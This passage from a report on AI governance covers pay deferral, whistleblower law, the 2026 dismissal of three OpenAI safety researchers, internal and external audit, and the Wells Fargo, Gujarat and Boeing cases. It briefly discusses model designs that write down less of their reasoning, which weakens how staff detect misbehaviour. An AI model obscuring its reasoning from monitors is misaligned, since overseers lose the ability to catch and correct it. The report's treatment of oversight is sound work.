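These methods have a limited effect. The insurer's head of AI had a threshold of 15%, his $60,000 bonus divided by the $400,000 he would lose after a failure. If the company defers the bonus and cancels it after a failure, his threshold falls only to 13% ($60,000 / $460,000). Deferral helps more if he is likely to leave. If he has an even chance of leaving before the failure comes to light, his threshold is 30%, and making the bonus cancellable even after he leaves lowers it to 23%. Both reduced thresholds are still far above the company's 3%.

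Clawback also gives him a reason to hide a failure until the clawback period ends, so the staff who record complaints and incidents should not report to him. He may ask for a larger bonus to make up for the wait, which would undo part of the effect.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?* (2018), a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England, found that the threat of losing a bonus reduced risk-taking. The effect was weaker when people had to reach a high target to earn the bonus, which is closer to a bonus for meeting a launch date. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), a theoretical analysis by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, found that moderate deferral of pay can improve care under some conditions but that very strict requirements backfire.

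Chan and colleagues (2012) found that US companies corrected fewer published accounts after adopting clawback. In a later study (2015), they found that managers had shifted from adjusting the accounts to changing real transactions, such as cutting research spending, and that total manipulation did not fall. An AI team might similarly avoid the failures its clawback clause names and neglect the others. Companies that choose clawback may also differ from those that don't, so neither study fully isolates its effect.

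### What exposing wrongdoing costs

A reviewer whose pay is well designed can still lose her job for objecting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the US securities regulator (7%). Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly.

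These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and the sample contains only detected frauds. It would not include people whose managers quietly fixed a problem, so the 82% figure overstates the danger of raising a concern at work. The figure better describes what happens when an employee publicly accuses a large company.

Money seems to encourage employees to speak up. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in industries where the government is not a major customer. AI risk has no close equivalent, because there is no recovered money to share when a dangerous test hasn't yet harmed anyone. Rewards can also tempt an employee to skip internal reporting or to wait while the harm grows.

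### Whom the AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees at companies that train the largest models. The companies may not forbid these employees to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and may not punish them for doing so. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

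The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Main gaps |
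|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Contractors, most other staff, smaller dangers, and reports to journalists or outside assessors |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees and job applicants | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no law the directive covers |
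| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody specifically. General state labour law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors | Under the labour law, a supervisor or a public body | Reports to outside assessors |

SB 53 may not protect an engineer who notices a danger while working on a product, because assessing risk isn't her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. The insurer's staff would also have to rely on general law, since SB 53 covers only developers.

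Disclosures to the attorney general matter because regulators may learn little from the company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested this allegation. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

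Legal protection can also arrive years late, and most people can't plan around such a delay. In 2017, US labour officials ordered Wells Fargo to rehire a manager who had lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order.

Direct access to the board can work faster. The insurer's reviewer could meet a board committee every quarter without executives present. If the meetings are routine, she doesn't have to risk looking like a troublemaker by asking for one. The directors need enough staff and technical advice to act on what she tells them, or they will pass her objection back to the executives it concerns.

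### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Both sides agree that the dispute involved sensitive information and outside contacts, but they disagree about almost everything else.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, the researchers had worried about new model designs that would write down less of their reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways staff notice that a model is misbehaving. Balesni drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed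 company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

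OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

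Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what Wang is alleged to have done wrong.

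Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India quotes him as saying that part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people.

The public record doesn't establish who leaked the information about Astra, what the deleted messages said or which policy each researcher broke. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI treats staff who have never objected to its plans the same way when they use Signal, which would be the most informative comparison. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it dismissed an engineer with no history of objections for the same conduct, while the researchers' account would be more convincing if it only warned her.

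The effect on colleagues is uncertain too. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear this, but he has a stake in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. An anonymous survey run by someone outside management could show how common the fear is.

SB 53 might give the researchers only limited protection. Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive could count as protected reports if a court found that he was a covered employee and had described a specific and substantial danger. A warning about where the whole industry is heading might be too general to qualify. Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not count, since the law doesn't list outside assessors among the recipients of protected reports.

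### How a legitimate secrecy rule silences people

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival could copy an unreleased design, and a criminal could use details of a model's weaknesses. But if staff can't tell what a confidentiality rule covers, they may keep quiet about much more than it requires.

Suppose an engineer at a developer wants to tell an outside assessor that someone switched off a monitoring system overnight. She thinks this is allowed, but sees a 2% chance that the company will later call it a breach and dismiss her. If dismissal would cost her $500,000 in pay and shares, speaking has an expected cost of $10,000, and she gains nothing by it. A written rule that clearly permits the conversation might reduce the chance to 0.1% and the expected cost to $500, without requiring the company to reveal more secrets. If the company dismisses someone without explanation, other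 employees will see speaking as riskier, even if the dismissal was justified.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, discusses the continuing dispute over these and other confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a published letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They gave few details about the risks, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out, so readers could not tell whether they had little to report or were not free to report it.

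OpenAI also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In both his case and the 2026 dismissals, OpenAI could have been enforcing its secrecy rules consistently or using them against critics.

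Anthropic and OpenAI have since set different rules for staff who talk to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR except in listed categories. This gives staff permission by default, but the exceptions include model architectures. An Anthropic employee who shared the OpenAI researchers' worry about less readable designs might therefore be unable to explain it fully to METR.

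Under OpenAI's arrangement with the evaluator Apollo Research, Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report her own manager in confidence can hardly use that route. OpenAI said assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

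Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that may be unflattering. Apollo can, however, disclose a refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce, another evaluator, can take disagreements over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. If an employee is willing to talk to Transluce, their concern could reach directors this way even if the public never reads it.

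A company can protect its secrets and still make it safer for staff to object. It can list what staff may not share, name the approved messaging system, and appoint someone outside the product line to answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. Before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, it can give a board committee its reasons in writing and let the employee respond. This shouldn't make objectors impossible to dismiss, because someone who expects to lose their job could then file an objection just to keep it. The committee only needs to check whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had raised no concern for the same conduct.

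## Auditing the arrangement from inside

A company can adopt good rules on pay, waivers and dismissals and then ignore them, so internal audit should check whether the rules are followed. For AI, the auditors also have to check whether the people who judge the risks are independent in practice, which they cannot learn from an organisation chart. The insurer's chart might show the risk reviewer reporting to the chief risk officer even though the head of AI still decides the reviewer's bonus.

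### What the auditor measures against

Without a written standard, management can dismiss any finding as the auditor's opinion. Auditors can cite three published documents. The Global Internal Audit Standards, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued in 2024, bar internal auditors from auditing their own recent work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, calls for internal audits by impartial auditors. NIST's AI framework calls for assessments by people who did not build the system.

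The rule against auditing one's own work is hard to follow for AI because few auditors understand the technology. Suppose the insurer's only auditor with machine learning experience left the AI team four months ago. She can explain the claims agent to her colleagues, but one of them has to audit it. Under the same rule, a head of internal audit who also runs the company's risk programme cannot audit that programme.

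Auditors may also rely on other people's checks. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* quotes an IIA standard under which heads of internal audit should coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. Relying on that work avoids duplication, but the auditor inherits any mistakes in it.

A company could meet all these standards with an impartial auditor who reads policies for a week and never opens a test record. The insurer therefore also needs its own criteria, specific enough that evidence could show it has broken them. "Nobody with a launch bonus contributes to a reviewer's appraisal" is a better criterion than the vague "Reviewers are independent" because an auditor can check it against personnel records in an afternoon.

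### The audit programme

The programme below tests six parts of the arrangement. A finding in the last column needs an explanation, but does not by itself prove that anyone's judgement was biased.

| Question | Test | Finding to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the reviewers? | Trace the reporting line and pay of everyone who signed the last five releases | A launch bonus anywhere above the reviewer |
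| Are the assessments sound? | Repeat the tests and risk estimates for a random sample of systems that passed | Systems that should have failed, or new estimates that are nearly all higher |
| Who gets exceptions? | Read every waiver and override, and every refused request | No refusals, or one person both requesting and granting |
| Do the limits stay fixed? | Apply each limit as it stood before the first result | Releases that pass only under the later limit |
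| Do scores cluster? | Plot all results, including failed attempts, against the limit | Many scores just inside it and few just outside |
| What happens to people who object? | Compare their later pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues | Objectors doing worse |

The auditor should compile the list of systems herself. If she uses the AI team's inventory, she will miss any system the team left out. She will find some of these by checking payments to model suppliers and records of which software can read customer data. She should also include systems that the team reclassified as low-risk, since those may have escaped review.

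If executives never override the assessor's advice, they may respect her judgment, or she may have learned what they want to hear. Her early drafts can help an auditor tell which. If her risk estimates usually fall after a meeting with the product team, the auditor should ask what new evidence the team brought.

Comparing limits before and after test results takes judgement too. Suppose the insurer changed six limits after seeing the results, and five of the changes made the tests easier to pass. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would loosen the limits 11% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The auditor learns more by repeating the release decisions under the old limits. If four systems would have failed, she can read the reasons for the changes that let them pass and ask who proposed them.

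### How many systems to re-test

Suppose a large company has passed several hundred AI systems, and 10% of them should have failed. If the auditor picks one at random, there is a 90% chance that it is sound. The chance that 20 random picks are all sound is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12%, so re-testing 20 systems will find at least one bad one with a probability of 88%. In general:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of bad systems)<sup>number re-tested</sup>

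| Share of passed systems that should have failed | Chance with 20 re-tests | Chance with 45 re-tests | Re-tests needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 22 |
| 5% | 64% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 36% | 230 |

A random sample of 20 approved systems can expose a badly flawed review process but will usually miss an occasional mistake. If the audit finds no bad ones among the 20, as many as 14% of all approved systems could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. The same sample reveals more when a company has few systems. If a company has approved 40 and four are bad, a random 20 will include at least one of the four 95% of the time.

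These figures hold only if the re-test detects every bad system. If it detects only half of them, a company where 10% are bad looks like one where 5% are, and the auditor's chance of finding at least one with 20 re-tests falls from 88% to 64%. Repeating the builders' own test with the same data is likely to miss the same faults, so she needs some new test cases. The sample must also be random, because a product team that chooses which 20 systems she sees can make her chance of finding a fault as low as it likes.

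### Thirty approvals in a row

An auditor may notice that a reviewer has approved the last 30 proposals. If a competent reviewer should refuse 10% of proposals, the probability of 30 consecutive approvals is about 4% (0.9<sup>30</sup>). That is low enough to justify a closer look, but it does not mean the reviewer is 96% likely to be failing. Among 25 good reviewers, about one would have such a run by luck.

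Good reviewers can also have long runs of approvals because teams fix or withdraw weak proposals before the formal review. If early conversations with the reviewer reduce the share of proposals that deserve refusal from 10% to 2%, the chance of 30 approvals in a row rises to 55%. The auditor should therefore ask for withdrawn proposals, early drafts and approvals with conditions. If the reviewer's comments led a team to redesign its system, the run of approvals is a sign of the reviewer's influence.

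If those files are empty, a second reviewer can judge the same 30 proposals without knowing the outcomes. This also tests the assumption that 10% deserve refusal, which is otherwise a guess. If the second reviewer would have refused five, the auditor can give those five to a third person, since the second reviewer may just be stricter.

### Scores just inside the limit

The insurer's limit of one wrongful refusal in 400 claims allows at most seven errors in a test of 3,000 claims. Suppose the insurer has tested 40 versions of its agent over several years, and 14 narrowly passed with six or seven errors while two narrowly failed with eight or nine. If results this close to the limit were equally likely to pass or fail, at least 14 of these 16 versions would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

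The innocent explanation is that engineers keep fixing a version until it passes and then stop, which is what the limit is for. A team can also repeat a test until it gets a lucky result. A version that wrongly refuses one claim in 300, which is worse than the limit allows, has a 22% chance of passing a single test on 3,000 fresh claims, but a 71% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

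An auditor can use the log of attempts to tell a real improvement from a lucky pass. If the engineers changed the software between tests, and the final version also passes on new claims, the improvement is probably real. If they tested identical software five times and the release file includes only the last test, that would be a serious finding. The insurer can prevent this by counting all the attempts together, or by requiring a stated change to the software before each new test.

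### Wells Fargo's risk officer and auditors

Thousands of employees in Wells Fargo's retail business opened accounts without customers' permission or broke other sales rules to meet their targets. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. In their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the board's independent directors blamed the sales targets and the pressure to meet them. Executives called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

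Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to 2016. For most of that time, she reported directly to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank and was ultimately responsible for its sales targets. Russ Anderson had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk department. From January 2012, she also oversaw the team that detected sales misconduct. Her job therefore included challenging targets that her manager had approved.

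The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order the Community Bank to change anything and depended on Russ Anderson for information about its risks. In 2012, a regional leader told Loughlin that the targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt later told the regional leader to stop talking to him. After Russ Anderson's secondary reporting line moved to Loughlin in autumn 2013, he found her more open than before, but never as open as she should have been.

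The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought a case against her in 2020. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that she had failed to challenge the sales targets, build effective controls or pass on known risks. It also found that she had misled examiners who asked in May 2015 how many people the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. She gave figures totaling 190, although she knew the number was 1,000 or more a year. She replied that the OCC already had the information.

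The decision also faults her for not telling those examiners about the thresholds her team used to detect one kind of misconduct, which were 99.99% in 2014 and 99.95% in 2015. A team that investigates only employees whose activity is above such a percentile will flag five people in a workforce of 50,000 at the first threshold and 25 at the second, however many have broken the rules. An auditor who sees a stable number of cases should therefore check whether a threshold is keeping it stable.

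Internal audit was formally more independent, since it was outside the Community Bank and sent quarterly reports to a board committee. Yet in 2011 and again in December 2013, it rated the Community Bank's processes for catching misconduct "Effective". The auditors were reassured because the bank investigated allegations and dismissed the people responsible. They did not review individual allegations or interview bankers to learn why so many were breaking the rules.

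They made a similar choice in 2012, when they examined whether the pay plans encouraged misconduct. They concluded, mainly from the plan documents, that customer service and quality measures balanced the sales incentives. One auditor told the investigators that judging how the plans worked in practice was a job for the business and its risk staff. For years, the auditors also relied on the Community Bank's own branch inspections instead of doing their own. They stopped relying on those inspections in 2014, after finding that the inspection team had still not corrected faults identified two years earlier.

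They could have learned more from the share of new accounts that received a meaningful deposit. Customers who want an account usually put money in it, but this share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. An auditor could have phoned 20 randomly chosen customers with empty accounts. If one in ten of these customers had never asked for the account, she would have had an 88% chance of reaching at least one of them.

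The warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. Russ Anderson told American Banker, in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that 5,300 dismissals over five years meant less than one a year for each of the bank's 6,000 branches. But that figure includes only the people the bank caught. The directors' report isn't neutral either, because the directors had dismissed her before publishing it and had an interest in blaming managers for what the board had missed. They did accept that the bank, which moved 4,100 risk staff out of its business units in 2016, should have centralised them sooner.

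In January 2025, the OCC (2025) also announced findings against the chief auditor, David Julian, and Paul McLinko, the executive responsible for auditing the Community Bank. It found that both had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and had not adequately escalated it, and that McLinko had also failed to stay professionally independent of the Community Bank. The OCC had by then raised the penalties it first sought for the two auditors, according to Reg Report's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025). All three executives appealed, and the OCC settled later that year for far less.

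| Person | Sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Final settlement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson | $5 million and an industry ban | $10 million and an industry ban | No fine. She may work at a bank if she shows its chief executive the settlement order |
| Julian | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Russ Anderson denies the allegations. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that the auditors settled without admitting them, and quotes McLinko's lawyer as saying that McLinko did nothing wrong. The OCC maintains that its cases were fully supported. The administrative judge who had recommended the large penalties speculated to American Banker that the agency did not expect federal appeals courts to back it. Because the settlements ended the appeals, no court decided whether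 the findings against the three were right. The bank's audit ratings and reporting lines are much less open to dispute, because its own directors described them.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett's article on internal audit again starts from the board's dependence on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. When Schuett wrote the article, he found no public sign that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function.

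He sees three uses for an internal audit team. First, it could find risk controls that don't work. Second, it could examine how the company chose which dangerous abilities to test for and question how staff interpreted the results. The people who build a model often run its evaluations during training, and they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Third, it could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is following its safety framework. This is most valuable when the framework requires a pause, which would be very expensive and give everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

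An internal auditor can also give directors an independent view and receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who fears that a model is dangerous could tell the auditor without sending secrets outside the company, and the auditor could then take the concern to the board. This would suit developers with strict confidentiality rules, but staff would have to trust the auditor not to tell their manager.

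One of Schuett's suggestions creates a new conflict. If an auditor joins a discussion of test results and persuades the team to change its conclusion, she has helped to write the assessment. The IIA's rule against auditing one's own recent work should then stop her from auditing it. She can avoid this by only watching the discussion, noting her questions, and raising them in her report. If a problem is too urgent to wait for the report, she should speak up and let a colleague do the audit.

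Schuett also describes three limits:

- Internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months.
- Senior management can capture the auditors. They are independent in theory, but executives often find informal ways to influence them.
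- The benefits depend on individuals. Few people know both AI and auditing, and when he wrote there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer.

He recommends outside assessors as a complement because of the danger of capture. To address the shortage of skills, he suggests teaching AI to auditors and auditing to AI governance specialists. He doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, but he relies on studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may both prevent fraud and pay for good auditors, so these links don't show how much an AI developer would gain from internal audit.

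The Wells Fargo case supports his warning about individuals. The bank's large audit department could see that complaints were rising. In July 2012, the head of corporate security emailed senior auditors about a "spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters", but they did not follow up. One of them assumed that the sender was dealing with it. An AI developer whose auditors defined their job this narrowly would gain little beyond the appearance of oversight.

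A board committee can look for signs of capture. It can compare draft audit reports with the final versions and ask who approved the audit budget, who proposed the auditors' bonuses, and which audits the department cancelled and why. If serious findings keep turning into minor ones after meetings with executives, the committee should speak to the auditors who wrote the drafts.

Schuett doubted that all developers would set up internal audit voluntarily and thought regulation might eventually have to require it. He noted that the EU's code of practice, then unfinished, might cover it. The final code includes an assurance role that a head of internal audit can fill, but signing the code is voluntary.

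### Organisations too small to separate the roles

Suppose a 12-person insurance broker uses AI to draft 600 letters of advice a month. One technician built the tool and now tests and monitors it. The owner approves its use and saves a salary by using it, so even the most senior person gains from fewer constraints on it. The broker can't hire a risk department, but it can use compensating controls.

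| Compensating control | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who handles complaints reads 30 random letters a month | She skims them, or the technician picks them | Plant letters with known errors and count how many she finds |
| An automatic log records every change to the tool | The technician can edit the log | Ask him to change an old entry while someone watches |
| The broker sends its test limits to its accountant before testing | Nobody compares them with the results | Ask the accountant for the original and repeat the comparison |
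| Another broker's technician reviews the tool twice a year, in return for the same favour | Each goes easy on the other | Have a third person repeat one review |
| A colleague runs the tool for two weeks a year while the technician is away | The technician keeps running it remotely | Check who logged in during those weeks |

The first control takes little work and catches common faults quickly. If 5% of letters contain a serious error, a monthly sample of 30 random letters has a 79% chance of including at least one, and three months of samples have a 99% chance. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 would probably go undetected for well over a year, so the broker also needs to read every letter of the riskiest kind, such as those advising a customer to cancel a policy.

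Those figures hold only if the colleague recognises an error when she reads one. To check, the owner could mix ten letters with deliberate mistakes into her samples over a few months, making sure that none reaches a customer. If she normally catches 80% of errors, she has only a 3% chance of finding five or fewer of the ten. A score that low would suggest she needs more time, better training or a shorter list of things to look for. It might instead mean that the planted mistakes were unusually subtle, so the owner should show them to another experienced broker before blaming her.

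The owner has a stake in the tool too, so he shouldn't be the only person who sees the results. A part-time director or the company's accountant could receive them at the same time. The director should also have the power to suspend the tool, and this should be agreed in writing before a dispute arises.

If a control fails its test and the broker can't fix it, the broker can restrict the tool, for example by letting the AI gather the facts for each letter and having a qualified broker write the advice. This gives up much of the saving but makes a missed fault in the tool less likely to reach a customer.

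## Outside auditors chosen and paid by the company

Boards, regulators and customers often want an outsider's opinion as well as an internal auditor's, because the internal auditor depends on the company for her salary and her next job. But an outsider can depend on the company too. Suppose the insurer pays a consultancy $80,000 to audit its claims agent. The consultancy gains nothing from an early launch, but it wants the insurer to hire it again next year, and if the insurer dislikes the report, it can look for a more lenient firm.

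### Factories that could no longer choose their auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified firm for a yearly audit. The firm's staff visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

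Plants chose and paid their own audit firms, although the system's formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed engineers and scientists and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

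The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
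- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The old system continued at the other plants. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated some readings there too, and found that the auditors had been inventing results. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

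The new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This rules out the explanation that the experiment had attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement and many were still over the limit.

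Those plants had good reason to respond. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

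The researchers found some weaker evidence for two of the changes, the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize when the bonus started, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. The evidence for repeat readings is also tentative. At plants under the old system, audit firms became more accurate after engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment.

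Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes need each other, and a calculation for the insurer's consultancy shows why. Suppose it finds a serious fault, and reporting it adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the insurer will leave. If the insurer is worth $150,000 in future profit, honesty costs the consultancy $45,000 on average. Someone who rechecks a fifth of audits will catch a false report 20% of the time, so the penalty for being caught must exceed $225,000 ($45,000 / 0.2) to make honesty pay. In general:

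smallest penalty that works = business lost by an honest report / chance of being caught

If an outside body assigns the consultancy at a fixed fee, the consultancy won't lose future business from the insurer by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter a false report. But if nobody rechecks the work, no penalty will deter a false report, and the insurer could secretly pay for one. Repeating some of the tests without changing who hires the consultancy would therefore help only if the penalties were severe.

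Some AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, and the insurer could similarly have someone repeat a test for wrongful refusals, but repeating a measurement can't check a judgement that a new model is unlikely to help a terrorist. Gujarat also had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, while only a few organisations can assess the most capable models. Assigning evaluators at random from a list of four might send the weakest one to the most dangerous model.

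### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The company or bank issuing the debt usually chooses and pays the agency, although investors rely on its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affects them.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one credit rating agency judged the same complex bundles of debt. One team handled the agency's business, and the other monitored debts after the agency had rated them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency later lowered. A lack of skill across the agency cannot explain this difference, because both teams worked there.

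Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose. A difference in method alone would produce a similar gap for every client, so this pattern suggests that the fees influenced the ratings. The pattern could also arise if clients who bring in more business are harder to rate.

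In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would be paid upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. An AI developer that pays its evaluator in advance removes the same small part of the problem, since it can still hire a different evaluator next time.

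### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

An assessor can have official authority and still depend on the company it assesses. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft better than FAA staff do. At Boeing, these employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

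In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results in its 2020 report on the aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

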